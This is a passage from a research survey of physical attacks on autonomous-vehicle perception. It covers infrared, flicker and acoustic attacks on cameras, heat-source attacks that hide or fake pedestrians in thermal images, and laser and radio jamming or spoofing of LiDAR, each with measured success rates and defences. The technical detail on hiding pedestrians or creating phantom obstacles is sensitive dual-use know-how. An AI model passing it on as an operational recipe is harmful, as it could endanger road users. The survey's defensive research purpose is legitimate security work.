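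The laser and the lamp suit different attackers. The laser works from much further away, while the lamp and its film together cost less than 50 US dollars and can produce a label the attacker chooses. Nobody has compared them directly, because Zimmer and colleagues could not obtain the laser attack's code.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, a spinning arm of infrared lights in front of the sign. If the exposure lasts at least one full turn, the camera records a disc or a pair of wedges. People see neither, and the attacker can switch the lights off remotely. Across 12 models, success ranged from zero to 100 percent, depending on the model, shape and distance. With a stop sign, most models were safe at 5 metres and vulnerable at 15 and 20, but Faster R-CNN failed only for the wedges at 20 metres. The attack does not work in bright daylight.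 To fool a camera with a 1/1,000-second exposure, the arm would have to turn 60,000 times a minute.

### Filtering out the infrared

An infrared-cut filter stops all of these near-infrared attacks at the lens. Kühr and colleagues tested one on the same type of sensor they had attacked. The attack fooled both classifiers on every image without the filter, but with it both classified every image correctly, at an average confidence of about 93 percent.

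Zimmer and colleagues call such filters infeasible because they impair a camera in the dark, when infrared helps it detect lane markings, and because fitting them across a large fleet would be expensive. The objection is reasonable for cars already on the road, but a new design could use a filtered camera for signs and an unfiltered one for dark roads, though the maker would have to pay for both. Zimmer and colleagues also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the signs, but it made them considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

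Software is a weaker substitute. Sato and colleagues used physical characteristics of laser reflections to detect 96 percent of their attacks, with false alarms on 6.7 percent of normal images. Their method does not work against the lamp, whose light lacks the strong speckle of a laser. Kühr and colleagues looked for the excess of red and blue around overexposed areas. Their method raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images, but it caught between 55 and 99 percent of attacked images, depending on the test. The rule must also be worked out again for each type of sensor.

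To detect the lamp attack, Zimmer and colleagues counted the separate shapes in the image, because the projected squares add many edges to a sign. This cut the attack's success to about 2 percent with a stationary camera and 25.3 percent from a moving car. However, they chose the thresholds using the same experimental images, and needed a threshold of 22 shapes for the stationary images but 9 for the moving ones. An attacker who knew about the check might also use fewer squares to avoid it.

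PatchCleanser, a certified defence that covers parts of the image and checks whether the label changes, works poorly on traffic signs. Covering one digit of a speed limit can change its meaning even without an attack, and Sato and colleagues found that the method gave wrong certificates in at least 33.5 percent of cases. Defences that check for inconsistent labels across frames can also fail. In one of the videos Zimmer and colleagues recorded from a moving car, the classifier output the attacker's label in all but one of 163 frames, so there was almost no inconsistency to detect.

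### Flicker and the rolling shutter

Most car cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of an image one after another, usually from top to bottom. If a sensor reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, each row starts 20 microseconds after the one above. A lamp that flickers 500 times a second completes a cycle every 2 milliseconds, and the sensor reads 100 rows in that time. If the lamp is on for half of each cycle, the image has ten bright bands and ten dark ones. People see steady light because the eye cannot follow flicker faster than about 50 to 90 cycles a second.

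Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used coloured light of this kind to change how a classifier reads a sign. In simplified form, the value of a pixel in row v is

I = A + B · g(v)

where A is its value in the surrounding light, B is what the lamp would add if it stayed on at full power, and g(v) is the lamp's average output, from 0 to 1, during that row's exposure. With the 500-hertz lamp and an exposure of 0.2 milliseconds, g switches between 0 and 1 over about ten rows, which gives fairly sharp stripes. At 1 millisecond the stripes fade gradually into each other. At 2 milliseconds every row receives exactly one full cycle, so g is 0.5 everywhere and the stripes vanish. Strong sunlight hides them differently, by making A much larger than B.

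The stripes also have to stay in place. At 30 frames a second, the lamp goes through 16⅔ cycles between frames, so the pattern shifts by about 33 rows with each frame and the label may change with it. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. Guo and colleagues therefore matched the flicker to the camera's frame rate and adjusted the pattern by tracking the car from the roadside. Without this timing, the classifier misread a stop sign in 54.5 percent of frames on average, but the most common wrong label appeared in only 22.4 percent.

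With the timing, the attack caused errors in an average of 81.5 percent of frames when the attacker knew the model's internals, and 73.4 percent when the attacker could only query it. To choose the label the classifier assigns, the attacker also has to know when each frame starts, which required a sensor attached to the victim's car. In this targeted attack, the classifier read the stop sign as a "priority road" sign in about 83 percent of frames. The team ran these tests by day under partly cloudy skies, at about 10 kilometres per hour, and found no clear effect of speed up to 30 kilometres per hour. In the laboratory, the targeted attack worked well at exposures of 1/750 of a second or less and never worked at 1/250.

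A longer exposure would remove the stripes, but Guo and colleagues note that cameras on moving vehicles usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid blur. A longer exposure would also help the spinning infrared display attack, which depends on it. Global-shutter cameras avoid this trade-off because they expose all rows at once, so flicker brightens or dims the whole image evenly, but they cost more.

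Reading the rows in random order would scatter the stripes into thin lines that no longer match the attacker's design. But neighbouring rows could then be read almost 20 milliseconds apart, so an object crossing the image at 1,000 pixels per second would move by up to 20 pixels between them and have ragged edges. Starting each frame at an unpredictable time would distort the image less. It would make it hard for the attacker to keep the system on a chosen label, though the stripes could still cause other errors, which a check across frames might detect. A second camera with a different lens or exposure usually protects against stripes designed for the first, unless the car uses it only as a backup.

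### Sound and the stabiliser

Some cameras have a stabiliser that measures rotation with a tiny vibrating gyroscope and moves the lens or sensor to compensate. Sound at the right pitch can shake the gyroscope so that it registers false rotation. The stabiliser then moves a still camera's lens or sensor, which blurs the picture. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) designed such blur to make detectors miss objects, mislabel them or report objects that were not there. They tested it on four academic detectors and the one in Baidu's Apollo.

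Longer exposures produce more blur. Suppose a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 2,000 pixels, about 33 pixels per degree, and its gyroscope gives a false reading of 10 degrees per second. During an exposure of 1/50 of a second, the stabiliser turns the view by 0.2 degrees and smears each point over nearly 7 pixels, enough to make the digits on a distant sign unreadable. At 1/1,000 of a second, the smear is a third of a pixel. The attack should be much more dangerous at night, when cameras need longer exposures.

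Padding around the gyroscope weakens the sound but adds bulk and may trap heat. The camera can also check the gyroscope's readings against those of the car's other motion sensors, as long as the same sound does not disturb them too. Leaving out the stabiliser removes the weakness but causes more blur on rough roads.

### Interference with the readout

Radio energy can enter a camera after light has become an electrical signal, when a wire between the sensor and the digital converter acts as an antenna. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2022), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, studied CCD sensors that expose all their pixels together but read out the charges in sequence, so the timing of the interference determines which pixel it changes. The researchers could alter the brightness of individual pixels and disrupt automatic barcode reading without needing a line of sight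 to the camera.

Car cameras mostly use CMOS sensors, many of which convert the signal on the chip, leaving less wiring exposed. Results for CCD sensors may therefore not apply to them. Metal shielding and shorter cables reduce interference in both types, but they add weight and cost, and the shield needs an opening for the lens. Many sensors also have a few covered pixels that should always read black. Software could treat an unexpected signal in these pixels as a sign of interference, but it would miss a short pulse that arrived while the sensor was reading other pixels.

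## Heat sources and thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it can pick out a pedestrian in complete darkness. Zoox and Nuro have built such cameras into their self-driving vehicles, and DJI and Skydio use them on drones. Printed colours hardly show up in thermal images, so an attacker has to change temperatures. Most published attacks put something warm or cold on a person's body. More recent attacks place a hot object in view, which disrupts how the camera turns heat into an image.

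### From heat to grey levels

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. The power from each square metre is

M = ε · σ · T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the material. Skin at 34 °C (307 kelvin) emits about 21 percent more than a wall of equal emissivity at 20 °C (293 kelvin). Polished metal has a low emissivity, so it emits little and mostly reflects the heat of its surroundings. The formula covers all wavelengths, but the thermal cameras in cars and drones typically record only long-wave infrared, from 8 to 14 micrometres. Those wavelengths are roughly ten times as long as the near-infrared light that fools ordinary cameras. Ordinary glass blocks them, so the lens consists of a material such as germanium.

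The camera has an array of bolometers behind its lens, tiny elements whose electrical resistance changes as they absorb radiation and warm slightly. The camera measures this change. An uncooled camera has no refrigeration to keep the array at a steady temperature, so each pixel's readings drift differently. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the camera corrects this every few minutes through non-uniformity correction, which calculates an offset for each pixel and applies it to the images that follow. Some cameras close a shutter to do this, which interrupts the video. Modern car cameras usually estimate the offsets from an average of recent images instead.

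The raw image has 14 or 16 bits per pixel (16,384 or 65,536 possible values), but detectors usually take 8-bit images with 256 grey levels. Equalisation converts the raw image to 8 bits. The simplest method is linear, making the coldest point in the scene black, the hottest white, and everything else a proportionate grey. Many car cameras use plateau equalisation, which counts the pixels at each raw value, caps each count at a set plateau limit, and spreads the excess over the other values. This stops a large uniform area, such as the road, from dominating the contrast.

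### Bulbs, patches and insulated coats

*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the first physical attack on thermal person detectors. The team first tried the method that Thys and colleagues had used for printed patches, in which a program adjusts every pixel. The resulting patch worked in simulation but could not be built, because it was full of fine grey speckle and no printer can produce a pattern of temperatures.

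They then limited the program to shapes they could make. In a thermal image, a small light bulb appears as a round spot that fades outwards along a bell curve:

g(x, y) = s · exp( −[(x − p)² + (y − q)²] / 2w² )

Here s is the spot's brightness at its centre, w is its width and (p, q) is its position. The bulb fixes s and w, so the program only had to optimise each bulb's position. It used the gradients of the YOLOv3 detector to move the spots until the objectness score was as low as possible. The team then built the pattern as a handheld board.

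On altered images, the pattern cut YOLOv3's average precision for people by 64.12 percent, while a blank patch of the same size cut it by 29.69 percent. When volunteers were filmed walking 3 to 15 metres from a thermal camera, the patterned board cut average precision by 34.48 percent and a blank board cut it by 14.91 percent, so covering part of the body may explain over two-fifths of the effect.

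The pattern worked moderately well against detectors it was not designed for. In simulation, it cut RetinaNet's average precision by 25.86 percent. A new pattern designed against three other detectors at once raised this reduction to 46.95 percent, but the real board achieved only 25.17 percent. People can also easily see a board of glowing bulbs, and *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that heated devices need a power supply and careful control.

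*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used adhesive warming and cooling patches that a person can wear under clothing. These appear in thermal images as plain light or dark blocks, so the attack could vary only their size, shape and position. A search program built each patch from squares in a three-by-three grid and tested many arrangements at once, moving them step by step towards the best found so far. This kind of search needs the detector's scores but not its gradients.

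Four simulated patches cut the average precision of YOLOv5 from 94.8 to 43.0 percent. Random placement without overlaps cut it only to 74.7 percent, so the positions matter. In the laboratory, real patches hid the wearer more than 90 percent of the time at 1 and 2 metres, but only about 34 percent of the time at greater distances up to 4 metres, the furthest tested. The camera's resolution of 160 by 120 pixels blurred the patches, so a sharper camera might be vulnerable from further away. The transformer-based detector DETR resisted the simulated attack best, missing only 4.5 percent of the people it had previously found, although its average precision fell from 94.2 to 65.1 percent.

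The blocks also disappear from view when the wearer turns. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) addressed this with a garment covered in a QR-code-like pattern of aerogel, which insulates so well that it looks dark in a thermal image. Zhu, Huang and colleagues report in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) that seven people needed 15 days to make this garment. They add that insulating a garment completely has only a weak effect, probably because the dark outline still has the shape of a person.

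Their own design, from August 2026, starts with 3D models of a body and a coat, both covered with real thermal photographs. The coat was photographed by day and night, indoors and outdoors. A program then moved and rotated dark squares on the coat to lower YOLOv9's objectness score. At each step it rendered the figure from random angles and distances in front of real street scenes, which applies expectation over transformation to a whole body. For the physical test, the team fixed aerogel squares in the same positions inside a real coat, out of sight.

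Volunteers turned on the spot while being filmed from 3, 5 or 7 metres away. The table gives the share of images in which YOLOv9 missed the wearer.

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Aerogel squares in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Aerogel squares in optimised positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

These rates count only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7. A lower threshold would detect more wearers but also cause more false alarms. The coat's success rate stayed above 77 percent at every viewing angle but fell quickly beyond 8 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds, so the coat is probably a greater threat to surveillance cameras than to cars, which have to detect people much earlier. When the wearer crossed their arms, the success rate fell from 81.06 to 60.79 percent. In weather above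 about 30 °C, the squares come close to body temperature and the pattern fades.

The coat made for YOLOv9 hid people from YOLOv8 in 50.11 percent of images, but from the transformer-based detector DINO in only 18.55 percent. A second coat, designed against three detectors, raised these figures to 68.33 and 57.29 percent.

Training a detector on attacked images worked much better against the patches than against the coat. With this training, YOLOv5 reached an average precision of 91.6 percent under the simulated patch attack, and Wei and colleagues found no loss on clean images. The training was the most effective of nine defences against the coat, but it only reduced the simulated success rate from 86.38 to 75.10 percent. Zhu and colleagues used one attacked image for every nine clean ones, because a higher share lowered average precision on clean images by more than 10 percent. The coat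 attack may also be harder to learn because a coat allows many more arrangements than four plain blocks.

These attacks are hard to rank because the bulb, patch and coat experiments use different detectors, cameras, distances and measures of success. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier infrared work for inconsistent evaluation. A fixed pattern may also fail as conditions change. *AdvDyn* (2026) notes that the pattern's edges blur and its temperature drifts, and proposes patches that use emissivity to adapt to their surroundings.

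### A hot object that hides a pedestrian

A hot object beside the road can hide a pedestrian in ordinary clothes from a thermal camera. Bhupathiraju and colleagues demonstrated this with a cheap heat lamp that gives off no visible light. Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, observe that attacks on the camera's processing require more knowledge of the camera than wearable patterns do, but less control over the scene. Manufacturers publish much of this knowledge in their manuals.

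Linear equalisation makes the attack possible. If T is the temperature at one point, and T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest temperatures in view, then

grey level = 255 · (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

If a pedestrian is 14 degrees warmer than the background and the whole scene covers 30 degrees, the pedestrian differs from the background by 255 × 14/30 = 119 grey levels. If a hot object then stretches the range to 190 degrees, the difference shrinks to 255 × 14/190, or about 19 grey levels, an 84 percent loss of contrast even though the pedestrian's temperature hasn't changed.

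The team measured similar losses with the InfiRay T2S, one of three cameras they tested. A lamp 2 metres from the camera cut the pedestrian's brightness by 91 percent, and one 20 metres away cut it by 50 percent. The loss did not depend on where the pedestrian stood, because linear equalisation applies the same scale to the whole image.

The team found that plateau equalisation, which is meant to preserve contrast, can also behave linearly. This happens when no peak in the pixel count reaches the plateau limit, so the camera has nothing to cut off and redistribute. It tends to occur in scenes with a wide mix of temperatures. With a limit of 2,500, no peak reached the limit in 19 percent of images in a driving dataset from the camera maker FLIR, and in 35 and 61 percent of images in two other thermal datasets. With a limit of 3,500, the shares rose to 32, 56 and 70 percent.

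To test detectors, the team added the lamp's heat to images from the FLIR dataset and applied linear equalisation. They reported an overall drop in mAP of 50 percent for pedestrian detection and 45 percent for fusion models, which combine thermal and visible images, but individual models varied widely. Pedestrian scores fell below 10 percent for all three thermal detectors, from 73 percent for Faster R-CNN, 35 percent for YOLOv5 and 30 percent for YOLOv8. Among the fusion models, a version of Faster R-CNN lost 80 percentage points on pedestrians and DAMSDet, which uses a transformer, lost 31. Because the team equalised every image this way, the drops apply to scenes that trigger the weakness, not to average driving.

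Other equalisation methods are also vulnerable. One called CLAHE adjusts contrast separately in each part of the image, so the attacker has to place the heat source in the same part as the target. In simulation, the detectors still missed 66 to 81 percent of pedestrians.

For the road test, the team mounted the cameras on a car and drove at 40 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. All three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from the FLIR Boson camera. They missed the pedestrian in 93 to 100 percent of images from the T2S and 43 to 78 percent from the XK-C130, whose maker uses its own equalisation method. The detectors also missed every pedestrian in the Boson's images from earlier night tests at a crossing, but the team had raised the camera's plateau limit for those tests to force linear behaviour. Detection might be better at another setting.

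### A false shape that outlasts the lamp

Non-uniformity correction can add a false object to a thermal camera's images. The method relies on a moving camera's view changing enough for real objects to average out over time, leaving only the sensor's drift. If a hot object stays in one place in the image during calibration, for example while the car waits at a red light, the correction treats part of the object's heat as drift. The camera keeps subtracting this heat after the car drives away, which leaves a dark shape in the image until the next calibration. A heat source with a human outline can therefore produce a false pedestrian that stays at the same place in the image as the car moves.

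The shape appears gradually. Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe the value of a pixel after calibration as a weighted average:

I_t = ω · I_new + (1 − ω) · I_{t−1}

I_new is the pixel's value in the new image, I_{t−1} is its previous average, and ω is the weight of the new value, about 0.2 for the T2S. After one step the shape has 20 percent of its final strength. After five steps it has 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent, and after 31 steps 99.9 percent. The shape took about 31 seconds to reach that level on the T2S, 41 seconds on the XK-C130 and almost three minutes on the Boson, by which time the car may be far from the lamp.

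In the road test, the car drove 500 metres at 40 kilometres per hour after the exposure. The detectors reported the false pedestrian in at least 91.8 percent of images from the T2S, 83.6 percent from the XK-C130 and 55.1 percent from the Boson. The 91 percent success rate in the paper's summary therefore comes from the most vulnerable camera. Fusion with a visible-light camera reduced false detections, but in simulation the two fusion models still reported the false pedestrian up to 56.4 and 69.7 percent of the time.

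The attacker's main obstacle is distance. The lamp was half a metre from the T2S and the XK-C130, and 3 metres from the Boson. The team expects that larger hot surfaces, such as engine parts, would work from further away. They also estimate an 83 percent chance of success at a two-minute red light if the camera recalibrates every minute, but their formula gives probabilities above 100 percent for longer exposures, so this estimate is unreliable.

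### Ghosts in the lens

Some of the heat from a strong source reflects between the surfaces of the lens and forms a second image, called a ghost. It appears on the opposite side of the optical centre:

(x_g, y_g) = (2x₀ − x_s, 2y₀ − y_s)

where (x₀, y₀) is the centre, (x_s, y_s) is the source and (x_g, y_g) is the ghost. In an image 640 pixels wide and 512 high, with the centre at (320, 256), a source at (100, 200) produces a ghost at (540, 312).

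The team found that a ghost in a thermal image keeps the outline of its source, so a hot shape with a human outline can create a phantom pedestrian elsewhere in the image. Ghosts in ordinary photographs usually take the polygonal shape of the camera's aperture, but thermal cameras typically have round apertures and lenses that scatter little long-wave infrared.

This attack was the least practical of the three on a moving vehicle. With the Boson standing still, the ghost fooled the detectors between 61 and 100 percent of the time. When the team drove towards the lamp at 2.5 kilometres per hour, the success rate fell to 76 percent for Faster R-CNN, 28 percent for YOLOv5 and 24 percent for YOLOv8. The lamp had to be within about 2 metres of the camera, and the attacker would have to keep adjusting it as the vehicle moved.

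### Changing the camera's processing

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a change to the signal processing for each weakness. Their equalisation method finds the sharp peaks that a lamp adds to the pixel count and excludes them when setting the scale. In the example above, this would reduce the range from 190 degrees back to 30 and restore the pedestrian's 119 grey levels. They report that it cuts the loss of mAP from 50 to 4 percent. In an outdoor test with a pedestrian beside the lamp, Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian in 96.3 percent of images at 20 metres and in all images at 5 and 10 metres. The method made little difference to 565 images with harmless heat sources such as sunlight.

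The new calibration method counts how many images in a row have raised a pixel's offset. If the count passes a limit, the camera stops updating that offset until it starts to fall. This removed the false shape from a sequence recorded with the Boson. The team also tested whether the method would erase a real person who stood still. During five minutes with a pedestrian in view, the method paused updates for only 3.6 seconds because small body movements kept resetting the count. Faster R-CNN still detected the pedestrian with 92 percent confidence.

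To remove ghosts, the software finds areas much hotter than a human body and darkens the pixels on the opposite side of the optical centre. This suppressed every ghost in the team's tests. A lens hood can also reduce ghosts, but it narrows the camera's view.

The team reports no adaptive attack on these defences, so the defences' success rates apply only to an attacker who is unaware of them. This matters because an adaptive attack got past PercepGuard almost every time in the drone experiments. A source whose temperature varies gradually across its surface might not produce the sharp peak that the equalisation method detects. Heat that rises and falls might keep resetting the calibration count, although it would probably leave a fainter shape. The ghost filter could help an attacker hide a real pedestrian, because it darkens whatever lies opposite a very hot object.

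Camera manufacturers would probably have to make these changes, because the processing runs on proprietary software inside the camera. The researchers have told the manufacturers about the weaknesses. Sara Rampazzi, whose group did the research, does not expect a reply, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026).

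## False and missing points in LiDAR

An attacker can send laser pulses into a LiDAR to create points where there is no object. They can also make real points disappear, which has proved harder to prevent.

### Why another laser looks like an echo

A LiDAR calculates the distance to an object as

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and t is the delay between firing and the echo. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires therefore appears as a point at 15 metres, and one that arrives 10 nanoseconds later appears at 16.5 metres.

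Most LiDARs use the same infrared wavelength. A filter can block sunlight at other wavelengths, but it lets through any laser that matches the sensor's own. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno et al., 2026) explains that a simple LiDAR cannot distinguish such light from a real echo if it arrives while the receiver is active. When several pulses arrive, the sensor generally keeps one of the strongest. An object scatters the LiDAR's light in all directions, so only a little returns to the sensor, while the attacker's beam comes straight from a laser. The sensor therefore usually keeps the false pulse.

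The sensor records each point in the direction it was aiming when it fired, without measuring where the returning light came from. An attacker at the roadside can therefore place false points to either side of their own position.

### Adding points and erasing them

The simplest phantom attack records the LiDAR's pulses and sends them back. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues explain in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that such a relay cannot create a point closer than the attacker. If the attacker stands 30 metres away, the LiDAR's pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to reach them and the reply takes another 100, so the nearest possible false point is at 30 metres. For a point at 5 metres, the false pulse has to arrive 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. It must therefore leave the attacker 67 nanoseconds before the LiDAR fires, so the attacker has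 to predict when that will happen.

Attackers can inject false points into older LiDARs because these sensors repeat a fixed firing sequence. Cao and colleagues relied on this in their 2019 attack on Apollo, using the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 lasers. They tried to create a false obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car, and they assumed white-box access to the detection network. They tested the effect on driving only in Apollo's simulator, with recorded road data. The false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another car from setting off after a red light. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* later presented a black-box phantom attack with a mean success rate of 80 percent, and proposed a different network architecture that cut this rate to 2.3 percent.

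A hiding attack can use the same precise timing to move an object's points far into the distance, or so close that the sensor discards them. A cruder method needs no timing. The attacker sends pulses so rapidly that at least one arrives during every detection period. The real echo still reaches the sensor, but the LiDAR picks an attack pulse because it is stronger, and calculates a distance from that pulse's arbitrary arrival time.

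If a LiDAR receiver accepts echoes from up to 120 metres away and jamming places a point at a random distance, that point has less than a 1 percent chance of landing within half a metre of the pedestrian who should have produced it. The pedestrian's points scatter along the laser beams, so the detector no longer finds a human-shaped group of points. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) simulated this on recorded street scenes in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* and found that only about 3 percent of points stayed within half a metre of their true position.

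This high-frequency attack is a form of jamming. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware hidden inside LiDARs, points out that jamming is usually easy to detect because it abruptly changes the density of points, and that its effects end when the interference stops. Spoofing is less noticeable but requires precise aim and timing, which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

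Many newer LiDARs vary their firing times at random. Manufacturers introduced this to stop LiDARs on different cars from interfering with each other, but it also defeats attacks that depend on predicting when the LiDAR will fire. A random shift of up to 100 nanoseconds would spread the points of a false wall over a depth of 15 metres. Random timing does not protect against the high-frequency attack, which works no matter when the LiDAR fires.

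Some LiDARs also check a "fingerprint". They appear to send two pulses for each measurement, with a gap between them that changes at random, and accept an echo only if it has the same gap. The check has to allow for small errors, and a fast enough stream of attack pulses will contain a matching pair by chance. Sato and colleagues estimate the chance of a match as

p = min(1, w / T)

where w is the error that the LiDAR tolerates and T is the time between attack pulses. If T is five times w, about a fifth of the measurements accept a false pair. If T is no longer than w, all of them do.

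If the attacker raises the pulse rate, the laser overheats and its pulses become weaker than the real echo. The ordinary high-frequency attack removed at most about 20 percent of points on the Hesai XT32 and AT128, two LiDARs with fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive version that fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object they want to hide. If that object fits within 20 degrees in each direction, the laser can stay off 97 percent of the time and fire much faster when it is on. The attacker needs only a rough idea of where the LiDAR is pointing, so small random changes in timing do not prevent the attack.

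Indoors, with the attack laser 2 metres from the sensor, the adaptive attack removed 96 percent of the XT32's points and all of the AT128's within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Covering a wider area leaves the laser less idle time. At a width of 60 degrees, the attack removed only 38 percent of the XT32's points, but still 90 percent of the AT128's. In an outdoor test with a stationary XT32, the attack made Apollo's detector miss a car 12 metres away 98 percent of the time over 15 seconds.

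A third LiDAR with fingerprinting, the Livox Mid-360, could not resist even the ordinary attack, probably because its check tolerates larger errors. Manufacturers could make fingerprints more complex by adding pulses, but Sato and colleagues note that doubling the pulses would double the laser power and might harm people's eyes. Using more of the permitted power for authentication would also shorten the sensor's range.

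### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Earlier laser attacks on LiDARs had worked only on vehicles moving at about 5 kilometres per hour or slower. Sato and colleagues built a device that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits and keeps a laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. They tested the device on a straight, flat private road, with a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane and 10 metres from the device. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards both, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour.

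The team used the ordinary high-frequency attack on a newer LiDAR, the Livox Horizon, paired with the manufacturer's detector, and the adaptive attack on the AT128, paired with a detector from Apollo. The table gives the results at 60 kilometres per hour, along with how often each detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: missed without attack |
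|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The success rate of at least 96 percent in the paper's summary comes from the Horizon, so it does not measure how well the attack works against fingerprinting. The result is still serious, because a car that relied on the Horizon alone would probably detect the pedestrian too late to stop. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 kilometres per hour as 20 metres, and half a second of reaction time would add about 8 metres. The attack worked about as well at 60 kilometres per hour as at 10.

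The AT128 results are harder to interpret. The adaptive attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian no more often than it did without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not fire, and they expect better equipment to fix this. As tested, the car would get about six scans between 40 and 30 metres, assuming ten scans a second. With a 13 percent chance of detection in each scan, it would detect the pedestrian at least once in about 57 percent of approaches if the scans were independent. The detector also performed poorly without an attack, so these results are weak evidence of how a commercial system would perform.

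For a phantom attack at the same speed, the team had to use an older LiDAR with a fixed firing sequence, the Velodyne VLP-32c. Their false wall averaged about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car, but only 410 within the last 10 metres. This may be enough, because a phantom needs to last only a few scans to cause hard braking.

The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under the high-frequency attack, it drove into the inflatable at up to 5 kilometres per hour. In a separate test at 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. This vehicle also carried the older VLP-32c, and its software detected objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. The crash therefore shows that missing points can keep a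 vehicle from braking for an obstacle, but not that the attack would make a vehicle with a newer LiDAR crash at road speed.

Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial self-driving car, which may have its own protection. Their device could aim at only one LiDAR and did not adjust for hills. It cost about 2,300 US dollars, plus more than 10,000 dollars for laboratory equipment, some of which could be replaced with cheaper parts. According to their presentation slides, they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies that develop self-driving vehicles, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate before publication.

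They recommend that a car check whether its LiDAR is working properly and slow down if it is not. The high-frequency attack produces a distinctive random pattern of points, which the car should be able to recognise. Slowing down would prevent many collisions, but an attacker could still slow or stop traffic.

### Radio interference instead of light

Radio energy can disturb a LiDAR through its wiring, as it can with some cameras. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed radio signals at five commercial LiDARs and produced four effects. Which effect occurred depended mainly on the signal's frequency.

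The mildest effect is a distance error of about 10 centimetres. The interference adds to the electrical signal from the light detector and shifts the peak that the LiDAR uses to time the echo. In simulations of this error, five object detectors, three of which also used a camera, kept at least 92 percent of their average precision.

Stronger interference removes points, either by swamping the receiving circuit so that the echo becomes undetectable or by disturbing the sensors the LiDAR uses to monitor itself. In one test, the VLP-16's temperature reading swung between −200 and 150 °C when the true temperature was about 40 °C. The LiDAR then apparently discarded its measurements as faulty. To separate the two causes, Jin and colleagues slowly reduced the interference. The points reappeared gradually at some frequencies, which suggests a swamped receiver, and all at once at others, which would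 be expected when a fault warning ends.

The self-monitoring can make a LiDAR switch off. Interference with the sensor that tracks the VLP-16's rotation reduced the reported speed from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute, and the LiDAR shut down. It stayed off after the attack ended and needed a restart to work again. This happened with two of the five models, at distances of 30 and 50 centimetres. An attacker might get that close to a car waiting at a red light.

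Finally, the team created false points by shaping the radio signal to imitate echoes. They injected more than 16,000 false points into the VLP-16, compared with at most about 3,000 in earlier laser attacks, and used false points to draw a pedestrian. This attack again depends on synchronising with the LiDAR's scan.

All five LiDARs lost points. Two lost all of them, while the three that use random timing and coded pulses lost only some. From 1 metre away, the antenna could point up to 35 degrees to the side and still hide a car, so an attacker does not have to aim carefully.

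Distance is the main limitation. The attack worked from any angle within 1.5 metres, but its greatest reach was 5.5 metres, compared with 110 metres for the laser. Jin and colleagues also tested a VLP-16 on a vehicle moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. A car that drove close to it stayed hidden in 87.2 percent of frames, and a stationary car beside the road stayed hidden in 83.5 percent while the victim vehicle turned. Metal shielding, filters and circuits that cancel interference common to two wires would help, but they would make the sensor more complex and expensive.

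### Objects that mislead a detector

An attacker can also put a specially designed object in the scene without interfering with the signal. The LiDAR measures the object correctly, so random timing and fingerprints offer no protection. The method resembles a printed patch, except that the attacker designs a shape instead of a pattern of colours.

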